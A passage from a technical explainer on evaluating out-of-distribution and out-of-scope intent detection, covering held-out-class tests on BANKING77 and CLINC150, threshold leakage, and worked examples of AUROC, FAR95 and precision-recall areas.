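| 39 (50%) | 1,560 | 1,520 | 84.1% | 66.1% | 78.4% |
| 58 (75%) | 2,320 | 760 | 76.0% | 39.6% | 66.5% |

The fixed system loses 11 points even though its ability to detect unknown messages stays the same. As unknown messages become rarer, false alarms make up a larger share of the messages it flags, which lowers its precision. The real system's 18-point loss therefore doesn't measure how much harder detection became.

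With 25% of intents known, the real system had a slightly lower F1 on the unknown class than a system that flags everything as unknown, though it was far more useful because flagging everything gives an F1 of zero on every known intent. An F1 of 85% on unknown requests is therefore weak evidence of a good system when three-quarters of the test messages are unknown. Accuracy has the same problem, since flagging everything scores 75.3%, compared with 78.9% for the real system.

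F1 on the known classes rose instead, from 70.9% to 81.0% and then 86.3%, partly because there were fewer unknown messages for the system to mistake for known ones. Neither change was visible in overall accuracy, which was 78.9% in the first two settings and 81.1% in the third.

Li and colleagues found that their method improved most over earlier ones when few intents were known, which they attribute to the larger number of unknown messages in the test. They may be right, but the scores alone don't show whether the method detects unknown messages better or just answers "unknown" more often. A report should therefore give the number of known and unknown test messages, the recall on unknown messages and the share of known messages that the system wrongly flags as unknown.

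AUROC doesn't depend on the proportion of unknown messages. When Lee and colleagues used it on BANKING77, plain confidence scored 0.84, 0.86 and 0.86 as the share of known intents rose, so detection did not become harder by this measure. The same may not be true of the boundary method, because the detectors and the training differed.

### How the unknown classes can leak into the settings

Researchers need to keep the held-out classes out of tuning as well as training. Nearly every detector has settings that researchers must choose, such as a confidence threshold. If they try thresholds of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 and keep the one that best detects messages from the held-out classes, they have fitted the threshold to classes they claim the system has never seen. The test score will probably be too high, because customers' future requests won't come from those classes.

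Some methods are hard to use without this kind of leak. Lin and Xu (2020) point out in *A Post-processing Method for Detecting Unknown Intent of Dialogue System* that two earlier detectors need unknown examples to choose their settings. Their own method divides the classifier's scores by a constant before applying softmax, which makes the probabilities less extreme. They choose the constant that makes the probabilities best fit the correct labels on known validation messages, so they need no unknown ones.

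Rules for validation data also differ between fields. In *Learning Discriminative Representations and Decision Boundaries for Open Intent Detection*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2022) require the validation data to contain only known intents. They contrast this with open-set recognition, a similar task in image classification, where researchers may use unknown classes to choose settings. Scores under these two rules should not appear in the same ranking.

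Choosing a confidence threshold without any unknown examples can make a simple method look weaker than it is. In the 2020 comparison, Zhang and colleagues had no such examples, so they used a threshold of 0.5 throughout. With 25% of BANKING77 intents known, the confidence method scored 41.4% on the unknown class, less than half the score of their boundary method. The AUROC of 0.84 in Lee and colleagues' experiments suggests that confidence can rank these messages fairly well, so the threshold may explain much of the poor result. However, the two experiments trained BERT differently, and one adjusted only its last layer, which may have made confidence less informative.

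A nested split provides examples for choosing settings without touching the real unknown classes. Suppose 39 of the 77 banking intents are known:

1. Divide the 39 known intents again, treating about 20 as known and the other 19 as unknown.
2. Train a classifier on the 20, and choose the settings that best detect messages from the 19.
3. Train a new classifier on all 39 intents, keeping those settings.
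4. Test it on messages from all 77 intents, of which 38 have played no part so far.

Lee and colleagues used a split of this kind. They also varied the share of intents treated as known in the inner split, because a developer doesn't know how many future requests will be unfamiliar. The method requires more training. It also needs enough classes, since there is hardly anything to divide if only three are known. Settings that suit a classifier with 20 intents may not be ideal for one with 39.

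Published descriptions don't always make clear whether a leak occurred. Zawbaa, Rashwan and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Out-of-Scope Intent Classification with Dual Encoding and Threshold-based Re-Classification*, write that they set their threshold without out-of-scope examples, but also that "unselected intents" served as out-of-scope examples during training and validation. If these intents were also the unknown ones in the test, the classifier had already learned from them.

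With 75% of intents known, their F1 on unknown BANKING77 messages was 93.3%, compared with 69.4% for the best earlier method in their table. A leak could explain part of this gap, but the test data may also have contributed. They added all 1,200 unsupported queries from CLINC150 to every dataset's test data, which raised the number of unknown messages in the banking test from 760 to 1,960. Flagging every message as unknown would then score an F1 of 62.8% instead of 39.6%. Many of the added queries are also easier to detect because they have nothing to do with banking. Scores from this enlarged test are not comparable with scores from the ordinary one.

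### Are removed classes like real unsupported requests?

Larson and colleagues object that removed classes form "a small set of coherent classes" that differ substantially from the known ones. Real unsupported requests cover many subjects and often resemble supported requests. If an evaluator removes the intent "exchange rate", the intent's 40 test messages are all about the same thing. A detector that recognises one of them as unfamiliar will probably recognise most of the others, so the 40 messages provide much less evidence than 40 unrelated ones.

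The objection applies most clearly to early tests such as those by Hendrycks and Gimpel, who removed five newsgroups in one experiment and two news subjects in another. It is weaker for BANKING77, where the standard test removes between 19 and 58 intents, many of them close to known ones. But even there, every "unknown" request belongs to an intent that was defined when the dataset was built, while the requests that cause trouble in use are often ones nobody anticipated.

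To test this directly, Larson and colleagues separately collected unsupported queries for CLINC150. The dataset covers 150 intents in ten areas such as banking, travel and cooking. Each intent has 100 queries for training, 20 for validation and 30 for testing, for a total of 22,500 supported queries. Another 1,200 queries fit none of the intents, with 100 for training, 100 for validation and 1,000 for testing.

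Some of the unsupported queries were mistakes by crowd workers who tried to write a query for a supported intent but produced one that fitted none. The others were answers to prompts about subjects found on websites such as Quora and Wikipedia. The researchers took no more than four queries from each prompt to keep them varied. Examples are "how are my sports teams doing" and "create a contact labeled mom".

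Only about 69% of the queries that workers wrote for these prompts were unsupported, and someone who knew all 150 intents had to check each one. The researchers lowercased all the queries and removed their final punctuation so that a detector can't use these details to recognise the unsupported ones.

They tried three ways of handling unsupported queries. The first adds "unsupported" as a 151st class and trains the classifier on examples of it. The second uses a confidence threshold chosen on the validation data. The third uses one classifier to decide whether a query is supported and another to assign an intent if it is. The table shows the results for BERT. Recall is the share of the 1,000 unsupported test queries that the system detected.

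| Method | Accuracy on supported queries | Recall on unsupported queries |
|---|---|---|
| Extra class, 100 unsupported training queries | 96.9% | 40.3% |
| Extra class, 250 unsupported training queries | 96.7% | 59.2% |
| Confidence threshold | 96.2% | 52.3% |
| Two classifiers, 250 unsupported training queries | 94.4% | 46.5% |
| Two classifiers, with 14,750 Wikipedia sentences added | 96.0% | 40.4% |

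With 100 training examples for the extra class, BERT classified nearly all supported queries correctly but treated 597 of the 1,000 unsupported ones as supported. Adding 150 more unsupported training queries raised recall on unsupported queries by 19 points. Wikipedia sentences were a poor substitute, perhaps because they differ so much from customer requests that the classifier learns little from them about difficult cases. The chatbot platform Rasa had the highest recall in any experiment, 66.0%, but classified only 90.9% of supported queries correctly.

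Larson and colleagues report recall instead of F1 because they consider false alarms less harmful. A customer who wrongly receives a fallback reply can rephrase the request. This choice is reasonable as long as they also report accuracy on supported queries, which falls if the system flags too many of them.

The objection about coherent classes doesn't apply to CLINC150, but its test is easier in one way because the system may learn from 100 or more unsupported examples or use them to set its threshold. The held-out-class protocol allows none. The test queries are different and come from different prompts, so this doesn't leak test data. A bank could do the same with unsupported messages from its own logs. However, crowd workers wrote the queries in response to prompts, so the mix of subjects may differ from what real customers ask about.

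The held-out-class test remains useful because it works with any labelled dataset, and evaluators can repeat it with many different draws of held-out classes. Some studies combine the two approaches, which can make their results hard to interpret. When 25% of CLINC150's intents are known, 3,360 of the 4,560 unknown queries in the standard test come from removed intents, so the score depends mostly on the coherent classes that the dataset's creators wanted to avoid.

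### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Progress on the held-out-class test has been steady but not dramatic. The table shows results on BANKING77 with 25% of intents known. All three teams used BERT as the encoder.

| Method | Accuracy | Macro F1 over all classes |
|---|---|---|
| Flag everything | 75.3% | 4.3% |
| One ball per intent (Zhang and colleagues, 2020) | 78.9% | 71.6% |
| Several balls per intent (Li and colleagues, 2024) | 83.1% | 75.2% |
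| One ellipsoid per intent (Zou and colleagues, 2025) | 85.8% | 77.8% |

Zou and colleagues also tested Llama 3, with both prompting and fine-tuning, and it did worse than their method. *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection via MiniLM Embedding* (Xu, Kang and Lü, 2026) reports the best detection so far on BANKING77, CLINC150 and the Stack Overflow questions. Its method uses a small sentence encoder and learns boundaries around several clusters of known messages.

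Supported queries in CLINC150 are now close to solved. *DeepOpen* (Song, Naseem and Yuan, 2026) combined four classifiers and correctly labelled 4,411 of the 4,500 supported test queries, or 98.0%. The system did not have to reject any queries in this test. As *Agentic Clustering* (2026) points out, papers use different versions of CLINC150, and some discard the unsupported queries. A reader who sees only "accuracy on CLINC150" therefore can't tell whether the score includes unsupported queries, which are the difficult part.

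Unsupported queries still cause many more errors. *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* (Rodrigues and Vas, 2026) compared a fine-tuned RoBERTa classifier with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small general model from Anthropic. RoBERTa learned "unsupported" as an extra class from training examples. Haiku received no examples, only a prompt that listed the intents and allowed it to answer that a query was out of scope.

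| System | Accuracy on supported queries | Recall on unsupported queries | F1 on unsupported queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 96.0% | 58.1% | 73.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, prompted | 89.2% | 85.6% | 85.0% |

RoBERTa handled 89.1% of the 5,500 test queries correctly, and Haiku handled 88.5%. RoBERTa made fewer errors on supported queries, while Haiku made fewer on unsupported ones. If the share of unsupported queries rose far enough above the 18% in this test, Haiku would be more accurate overall.

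Haiku also wrongly flagged more supported queries. The F1 and recall figures imply roughly 160 false alarms among the 4,500 supported queries, compared with about ten for RoBERTa. A developer could make RoBERTa flag more queries by adding a confidence threshold, which would raise both its recall and its number of false alarms. Rodrigues and Vas don't compare the systems at the same false alarm rate, so part of Haiku's 27-point advantage in recall may come from a greater tendency to answer "out of scope".

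They also tested whether models could handle new intents, not just reject them. They split CLINC150's 150 intents into two sets of 75 and trained RoBERTa on the first. It scored 96.8% on that set and 0% on the second, because its final layer has no output for intents that were absent from training. Haiku scored 94.3% on the first set and 93.9% on the second when the prompt listed the relevant intents, so adding a class to the prompt can be enough for a prompted model to recognize it.

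## How does AUROC measure whether unfamiliar text is noticed?

Accuracy and F1 in held-out-class tests depend on the threshold for answering "unknown" and on how many unfamiliar messages the test contains. AUROC depends on neither because it measures only how well the detector's anomaly scores rank messages from least to most suspicious.

### Five kinds of anomaly score

**Negative confidence** is the simplest. For class probabilities p₁ to pₖ, the score is

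−max(p₁, p₂, …, pₖ).

*Contrastive Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pretrained Transformers* (Zhou, Liu and Chen, 2021) uses 1 minus the confidence instead, which ranks messages in the same order.

**Energy** uses the class scores z₁ to zₖ before softmax turns them into probabilities. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed it as a replacement for confidence:

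E = −ln(exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₖ)).

The largest class score dominates the sum, so energy is roughly the negative of that score. A message that fits no class well has low scores for every class, so its energy is high. Softmax discards this information. Class scores of 6, 4 and 3 give the same confidence as scores of −6, −8 and −9, but their energies are −6.17 and 5.83. In a real example from Liu and colleagues, a familiar image had a confidence of 1.0 and an energy of −11.19, while an unfamiliar image had a confidence of 0.99 and an energy of −7.11.

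The two scores are linked by a simple equation:

ln(confidence) = energy + highest class score.

Liu and colleagues argue that familiar inputs tend to have lower energy and a higher top score, so adding the two cancels part of the difference that a detector needs. They add that training lowers the energy of familiar inputs because it raises the score of the correct class. Training tends to have this effect but doesn't guarantee it, because the usual loss depends only on the probabilities, which stay the same if every class score for a message rises by 10. Still, energy can be used without retraining the model, and *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), an evaluation on images of plant diseases, reports that it outperforms confidence.

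**Mahalanobis distance** measures how far a message's embedding is from the nearest class centre, relative to how widely the training messages spread in each direction. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, used it for images. It has four steps:

1. Run the labelled training messages through the classifier and take each message's embedding *h* from just before the final layer.
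2. Average the embeddings of each class *k* to get its centre μₖ.
3. Subtract from each embedding its own class centre, and compute the covariance matrix Σ of the differences. This matrix describes how much embeddings vary in each direction.
4. For a new message, calculate (h − μₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μₖ) for every class. The smallest value is the anomaly score.

Suppose embeddings have two dimensions, and messages of one class typically vary by 2 units horizontally but only 0.5 vertically. A message 2 units to the right of the centre scores 2² / 2² = 1, which is typical for the class. A message 2 units above the centre scores 2² / 0.5² = 16. Both are equally far from the centre, so a ball-shaped boundary would not distinguish them.

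The formula assumes that each class forms a bell-shaped cloud and that all the clouds have the same shape. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) tested image embeddings in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* and found that their distribution was not bell-shaped. The score can still rank inputs usefully, but it isn't an exact measure of how unlikely they are.

AUROC also depends on the choice of embedding. Developers usually take a single vector from the classifier's last layer, at a marker placed before the text. *Holistic Sentence Embeddings for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Chen, Bi and colleagues, 2022) instead averaged the vectors for all the words in all the layers, which raised the average AUROC over four training datasets from 0.967 to 0.993.

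**Distance to nearest neighbours** requires no assumption about the shape of the classes. Sun and colleagues scale every embedding to length 1, measure the distance from the new message to each stored training example, and use the *k*-th smallest distance as the anomaly score. They chose *k* = 50 for one image dataset and 200 for another. Using the 50th neighbour instead of the first presumably makes the score less dependent on a few odd training examples.

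When embeddings have length 1, the distance between two of them is √(2 − 2c), where *c* is their cosine similarity. A similarity of 0.98 gives a distance of 0.2, and 0.5 gives a distance of 1. Zhou and colleagues also tested scoring each message by the negative of its highest cosine similarity to any stored example. This score ranks messages exactly as the nearest-neighbour distance with *k* = 1 would, if both use the same stored examples.

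**Perplexity** comes from a language model, which assigns a probability to each word (or word piece) given the words before it. For a text of T words, it is

exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_T) / T),

where pₜ is the probability of the t-th word. If the four words of a message have probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.2, the perplexity is about 4.5. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 4.5 equally likely words. Dividing by T matters because the probability of a whole text shrinks with every added word, so long messages would otherwise look suspicious merely for being long.

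For *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, the researchers fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 on familiar text, so that text of the same kind would have low perplexity. (The formula printed in that paper is the inverse of perplexity, so low values are the suspicious ones there.)

The table shows what a developer needs in order to compute each score.

| Anomaly score | Needed from the model | Needed from familiar data |
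|---|---|---|
| Negative confidence | Class probabilities | Nothing |
| Energy | Class scores before softmax | Nothing |
| Mahalanobis distance | Embeddings | Labelled examples |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | Embeddings | Stored examples, with or without labels |
| Perplexity | Word probabilities from a separate language model | Text for fine-tuning that model |

If a commercial model returns only a label and its probability, a developer can still compute the first score, or add a language model to compute the last. Many other scores exist, but no score is best for every kind of unfamiliar text. *Classical Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Benchmark in Text Classification Tasks* (Baran et al., 2023) compares eight that developers can add to a finished text classifier, including one that combines embeddings with class scores.

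### From a threshold to a curve

Suppose the bank tests its detector on eight messages and uses negative confidence as the anomaly score.

- The confidences on four familiar messages are 0.99, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60.
- The confidences on four unfamiliar messages are 0.97, 0.70, 0.55 and 0.50.

An anomaly threshold of −0.65 flags every message with a confidence below 0.65. The true positive rate, or recall, is the share of unfamiliar messages that the detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of familiar messages that it flags by mistake. The table shows both rates as the bank raises the confidence cut-off.

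| Flag messages with confidence below | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.52 | 25% | 0% |
| 0.58 | 50% | 0% |
| 0.65 | 50% | 25% |
| 0.80 | 75% | 25% |
| 0.92 | 75% | 50% |
| 0.96 | 75% | 75% |
| 0.98 | 100% | 75% |
| 1.00 | 100% | 100% |

Plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate for all these cut-offs gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. It starts at the bottom left, where the detector flags nothing, and ends at the top right, where it flags everything. A good detector's curve rises steeply at first, because the detector catches most unfamiliar messages before it flags many familiar ones. A detector that scores messages at random flags about the same share of each group at any cut-off, so its curve stays close to the diagonal.

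AUROC is the area under this curve. In the example, the area consists of four vertical strips, each 0.25 wide. Their heights are 0.5, 0.75, 0.75 and 1, so the area is

0.25 × (0.5 + 0.75 + 0.75 + 1) = 0.75.

### The same number from pairs of messages

AUROC is also the probability that a random unfamiliar message gets a higher anomaly score than a random familiar one. The example has 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of one familiar and one unfamiliar message. The familiar message with confidence 0.99 has higher confidence than all four unfamiliar ones. Those with 0.95 and 0.90 each have higher confidence than three, and the one with 0.60 has higher confidence than two. The detector ranks 4 + 3 + 3 + 2 = 12 of the 16 pairs correctly, so the AUROC is 12 / 16 = 0.75.

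The two calculations agree because each strip under the curve corresponds to one familiar message. The curve moves right by 0.25 whenever the cut-off passes a familiar message, and its height there is the share of unfamiliar messages that the detector has already flagged, which are those with lower confidence than the familiar one. The first strip, for the familiar message with confidence 0.60, has a height of 2/4.

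A tie counts as half a correct pair. If the familiar message with confidence 0.60 had 0.55 instead, it would tie with one unfamiliar message and score higher than another, and AUROC would be 11.5 / 16 = 0.72. Ties become common when a system rounds its confidence to a few values.

Large tests contain too many pairs to compare one by one. CLINC150, with 4,500 supported and 1,000 unsupported test queries, has 4.5 million. Software can sort all the inputs by anomaly score instead, number them from 1 for the least suspicious, and add up the ranks of the unfamiliar ones. With *m* unfamiliar and *n* familiar inputs and a rank sum of R,

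AUROC = (R − m(m + 1)/2) / (m × n).

In the example, the unfamiliar messages have ranks 2, 5, 7 and 8. Their sum is 22, and (22 − 10) / 16 is again 0.75.

AUROC depends only on how a score orders the inputs, so any rescaling that keeps the order leaves it unchanged. For example, halving every confidence would make no difference. *Combine and Conquer* (Dadalto, Alberge and colleagues, 2024) makes this point about its own rescaled score. Energy and confidence can produce different AUROCs because they put inputs in different orders.

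In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel offer a rough scale for AUROC, which they describe as debatable and imprecise: 0.9 or more is excellent, 0.8 to 0.9 good, 0.7 to 0.8 fair, 0.6 to 0.7 poor, and anything lower a failure. In a small test, a detector can get a high AUROC by chance. With four messages in each group, a detector that assigns scores at random reaches an AUROC of 0.75 or more about 17% of the time, so the example doesn't show that the bank's detector works.

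### What does a value below 0.5 mean?

An AUROC below 0.5 means that the detector usually finds the familiar input more suspicious than the unfamiliar one. There are several possible reasons.

AUROC may be low because the model does better on the unfamiliar text. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* reports an AUROC of 0.451 for the confidence of a classifier trained on RTE, a natural language inference dataset, with SNLI, another inference dataset, as the unfamiliar text. The classifier was more accurate on SNLI (82.0%) than on RTE (75.1%), so its higher confidence on SNLI was reasonable. The low AUROC isn't a fault if the aim is to catch inputs that the model can't handle. Perplexity, which doesn't depend on whether the classifier can do the task, had an AUROC of 0.812 on the same pair.

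A model can also be more confident on text unrelated to its task. Hendrycks and colleagues found that several older sentiment classifiers without pretraining were often more confident on unrelated text than on film reviews. This is a real failure because no label fits the unrelated text.

The cause may also be a reversed sign in the code. Zhou and colleagues state that a higher score means the text is more likely to be OOD, but their printed formula for Mahalanobis distance has an extra minus sign. A program that followed the formula would turn their average AUROC of 0.985 for a normally fine-tuned classifier into 0.015. The energy formula in Chen and colleagues' appendix is missing its minus sign and logarithm, which would also reverse the ranking.

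An AUROC far below 0.5 still shows that the score helps separate familiar from unfamiliar text, because reversing the score would turn an AUROC of 0.10 into 0.90. But a developer can use the score this way only if they know in advance that it ranks texts backwards. Choosing the direction after seeing the test results would fit the detector to those particular unfamiliar texts, and other texts might need the opposite direction. An AUROC just below 0.5 may be due to chance.

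### False alarms at 95% recall

AUROC averages over all thresholds, but a working system uses only one. The false alarm rate at 95% recall (FAR95) measures performance at a single strict threshold. To calculate it, evaluators raise the confidence cut-off until the detector flags at least 95% of unfamiliar inputs, then measure the share of familiar inputs that it also flags. A lower FAR95 is better.

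The bank's example has only four unfamiliar messages, so catching 95% of them means catching all four. The cut-off must be above 0.97, which also flags the familiar messages with confidences of 0.60, 0.90 and 0.95, so FAR95 is 75%.

The unfamiliar message with confidence 0.97 has a large effect on this result. If its confidence were 0.75, a cut-off just above 0.75 would catch all four unfamiliar messages and flag only one familiar message. FAR95 would fall from 75% to 25%, while AUROC would rise only from 0.75 to 0.875. FAR95 depends mainly on the unfamiliar inputs that are hardest to detect. In larger tests it can leave out the hardest 5%, so one message matters much less.

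A detector that flags messages at random has a FAR95 of 95%, because it must flag 95% of all messages to catch 95% of the unfamiliar ones. Some of the older classifiers that Hendrycks and colleagues tested had false alarm rates of nearly 100% when the unfamiliar text came from 20 Newsgroups.

### The precision-recall curve

Precision is the share of flagged messages that really are unfamiliar. The bank's staff would have to read the flagged messages, and neither AUROC nor FAR95 measures this share. A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall for every threshold, and the area under it is often abbreviated to AUPR.

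One common way to calculate the area is to go through the messages from most to least suspicious and note the precision each time an unfamiliar one appears. In the example, the first two messages are both unfamiliar, so precision is 1 both times. The third unfamiliar message is fourth in the list, with a precision of 3/4, and the last is seventh, with 4/7. The average of the four values is 0.83. (Other ways of joining the points give slightly different areas.)

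Evaluators can also treat familiar messages as the ones to find and go through the list from highest to lowest confidence. The familiar messages are first, third, fourth and sixth, which gives precisions of 1, 2/3, 3/4 and 4/6 and an area of 0.77. The same eight confidences have two precision-recall areas, so evaluators have to specify which one they report.

Both areas also depend on the ratio of familiar to unfamiliar messages. Suppose the bank's test contained ten copies of each familiar message, giving 40 familiar messages and 4 unfamiliar ones.

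| Measure | 4 familiar, 4 unfamiliar | 40 familiar, 4 unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| FAR95 | 75% | 75% |
| Precision-recall area for finding unfamiliar messages | 0.83 | 0.59 |
| Precision-recall area for finding familiar messages | 0.77 | 0.97 |

The detector is the same, but each false alarm now occurs ten times, which lowers precision on unfamiliar messages. A random detector's area is roughly the share of messages that belong to the group it has to find. In the second mix, this is 9% for unfamiliar messages, so 0.59 is far above chance. For familiar messages it is 91%, so 0.97 is only slightly above chance.

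Hendrycks and Gimpel's test with five missing newsgroups shows the same effect in real data. AUROC was 0.75. The precision-recall area was 0.92 for finding familiar posts, where chance was 0.84, and 0.45 for finding unfamiliar posts, where chance was 0.16. A reader who saw only the 0.92 would think the detector was much better than it was. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) always uses one unfamiliar example for every five familiar ones, so its precision-recall areas can be compared with one another but not with areas from tests that use a different ratio.

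### Why Hendrycks and Gimpel chose AUROC

Hendrycks and Gimpel rejected accuracy for evaluating a detector that labels each message familiar or unfamiliar, because a useless detector can score high. If 95 of every 100 messages are familiar, a detector that never flags anything is right 95% of the time.

Accuracy also requires a threshold, and the best threshold depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. A bank with plenty of staff may be willing to have them read some ordinary messages to avoid missing unfamiliar ones, but a bank with few staff may not. Two researchers who chose different thresholds could get different accuracies from the same scores. AUROC lets them compare scores without first choosing a threshold.

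AUROC doesn't depend on the mix of familiar and unfamiliar messages because it uses only two rates, each calculated within one group. This is useful when nobody knows how common unfamiliar messages will be, and the mix in a test often depends only on how many examples each dataset contains. If the bank added more familiar messages of the same kind, the AUROC estimate would become more precise but would not systematically rise or fall.

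Hendrycks and Gimpel note that AUROC is not ideal when one group is much larger than the other, so they also report the area under the precision-recall curve. Nearly all later researchers have reported AUROC too. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) criticise relying on it in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, but they found no work on OOD detection that omitted it.

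### Which class is "positive"?

The meanings of "true positive" and "false positive" depend on which class is called positive. The calculations so far treated unfamiliar inputs as positive, as in medical testing, where a positive result means that the test has found something. Many papers instead treat familiar inputs as positive.

AUROC is the same whether familiar or unfamiliar inputs are treated as positive, as long as the scores are reversed along with the classes. With familiar inputs as positive, it is the probability that a random familiar message has higher confidence than a random unfamiliar one. The pairs are the same, and the detector still ranks 12 of the 16 correctly. Hendrycks and Gimpel express this as P(S > E) = P(−E > −S), where S is the score of an input from one class and E is the score of an input from the other.

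The false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, often written FPR95, does change. With familiar inputs as positive, FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector accepts by mistake when its cut-off is set to accept 95% of familiar inputs. In the bank's example, the cut-off must be 0.60 or lower to accept all four familiar messages. The detector then also accepts the unfamiliar messages with confidences of 0.97 and 0.70, so FPR95 is 50%.

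| | Unfamiliar inputs are positive | Familiar inputs are positive |
|---|---|---|
| The threshold must | Flag 95% of unfamiliar inputs | Accept 95% of familiar inputs |
| FPR95 is the share of | Familiar inputs flagged | Unfamiliar inputs accepted |
| FPR95 in the example | 75% | 50% |
| AUROC in the example | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Papers differ on whether familiar or unfamiliar inputs are the positive class, and Humblot-Renaux and colleagues warn that published figures with the same name are therefore different measures. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* treats unfamiliar inputs as positive. Liu and colleagues, Sun and colleagues, and *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) treat familiar inputs as positive. Baran and colleagues report FPR95 without saying which class is positive.

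The name FAR95 is also ambiguous. Hendrycks and colleagues use it for the share of familiar inputs flagged, which is also its meaning here, while Zhou and colleagues and Chen and colleagues use it for the share of unfamiliar inputs accepted. For classifiers trained on the film reviews in SST-2, with confidence as the score, Zhou and colleagues report an average FAR95 of 61.3%. They mean that the detector accepted 61.3% of the unfamiliar texts as familiar, but a reader who assumed the other definition would think it had flagged 61.3% of the film reviews. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) describes FPR95 misleadingly, linking it to "false alarms" although its definition counts unfamiliar inputs that the detector misses.

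Some papers report the share of unfamiliar inputs detected instead of the share missed. Lee and colleagues (2018) do this for images, using a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar ones. In one comparison, their method raised the share detected from 45.6% to 90.9%, which means the share missed fell from 54.4% to 9.1%.

The two versions of FPR95 also require different data to set the threshold. A bank can set a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar messages before it has seen any unfamiliar ones. For the nearest-neighbour score, *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) describes calculating the score for every familiar example, sorting the results, and putting the threshold at the value that only a chosen share, such as 5%, exceeds. To set a threshold that catches 95% of unfamiliar messages, the bank needs examples of them and has to hope that future ones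 will be similar.

Either version can change a lot while AUROC changes little. When Liu and colleagues replaced confidence with energy on an image classifier, average AUROC rose only from 0.909 to 0.919, but the share of unfamiliar images accepted at the 95% threshold fell from 51% to 33%. On images of textures, energy had a worse AUROC than confidence (0.852 against 0.885) but accepted fewer unfamiliar images (53% against 59%).

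## How much does the result depend on which unfamiliar texts are used?

An AUROC compares the anomaly scores of two sets of texts. The familiar set is usually the test split of the dataset that the classifier was trained on. The unfamiliar set can be almost anything, and replacing it often changes the AUROC more than replacing the detector does.

### Pairing unrelated datasets

Researchers most often take the unfamiliar texts from a dataset built for another task. For example, they might train a classifier on film reviews and test it on image captions. This takes little work because nobody has to write or label unfamiliar examples and every caption is certain to be out-of-distribution.

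To test detection, Hendrycks and colleagues trained classifiers on the film reviews in SST-2 and recorded the classifiers' confidence on SST-2's test reviews and on texts from five other datasets. For the two inference datasets, they joined each pair of sentences into one text. The table shows AUROC with negative confidence as the anomaly score. The bag-of-words classifier uses only which words occur in a text, not their order.

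| Unfamiliar text | Bag of words | BERT (base) | RoBERTa (large) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts (20 Newsgroups) | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Image captions (Multi30K) | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Inference pairs (RTE) | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Inference pairs (SNLI) | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Sentences for translation (WMT16) | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Average | 0.54 | 0.88 | 0.89 |

With captions as the unfamiliar text, the bag-of-words classifier looks like a fair detector. With newsgroup posts it ranks most pairs backwards. (One possible reason is length: a long post contains many words that count towards one label or the other, and these can add up to an extreme score.)

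BERT and RoBERTa have almost the same average, but RoBERTa is better on newsgroup posts and BERT is better on captions. The reversal is much larger in the false alarm rate at 95% recall (FAR95), and a researcher who used only one of these datasets would have concluded that one model was clearly better. To catch 95% of the newsgroup posts, BERT would wrongly flag 35% of the film reviews and RoBERTa 22%. To catch 95% of the captions, BERT would wrongly flag 22% of the reviews and RoBERTa 61%.

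Few users would send any of these texts to a film-review classifier. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* leaves out pairs from different tasks because users usually know what a system is for. Such mistakes are more plausible when no person chooses the input. In the document-processing systems that Baran and colleagues have in mind, for example, a file can end up in the wrong queue.

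Unrelated datasets also differ in many ways, including topic, length, vocabulary and layout, and a detector can succeed by responding to any of these. A low AUROC on such a pair is therefore a clear failure, but a high one is weak evidence that the detector would flag an unlisted banking request, such as the one about the swallowed card.

### Why confidence can miss a change of background

Arora, Huang and He give a mathematical reason to expect different detectors to notice different shifts. They write *s* for the semantic features of a text *x* and *b* for its background features, and assume that the two are independent, so that

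p(x) = p(s) × p(b),

and that the background is equally likely under every label *y*, so that p(b | y) = p(b).

A classifier estimates p(y | x), the probability of each label given the text. By Bayes' rule, this is proportional to the probability of the text given the label, times how common the label is:

p(y | x) ∝ p(x | y) × p(y) = p(s | y) × p(b) × p(y).

The factor p(b) is the same for every label. It disappears when the classifier scales its probabilities to add up to one, which leaves

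p(y | x) ∝ p(s | y) × p(y).

(Splitting p(x | y) into two factors also requires *s* and *b* to be independent within each class, which is a slightly stronger assumption than the one they state.)

Suppose praise and blame are equally common, and the opinion words in a review have a probability of 0.08 under praise and 0.02 under blame. Confidence in "praise" is then 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.02) = 0.80. If the same words appear in a book review, whose background is a thousand times rarer in the training data, both probabilities in this calculation shrink by a factor of a thousand and confidence is still 0.80. A language model instead estimates p(x), which falls by a factor of a thousand, so perplexity should rise for the book review.

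Arora, Huang and He checked this reasoning on artificial data, where they could calculate the ideal classifier and the exact probability p(x) of every example. The ideal classifier gave the background features a weight of zero, so its confidence did not get better at detecting changes in the background as those changes grew, while p(x) did. When they changed the semantic features instead, confidence was generally the better detector, because p(x) also varies with the background features, which had stayed the same.

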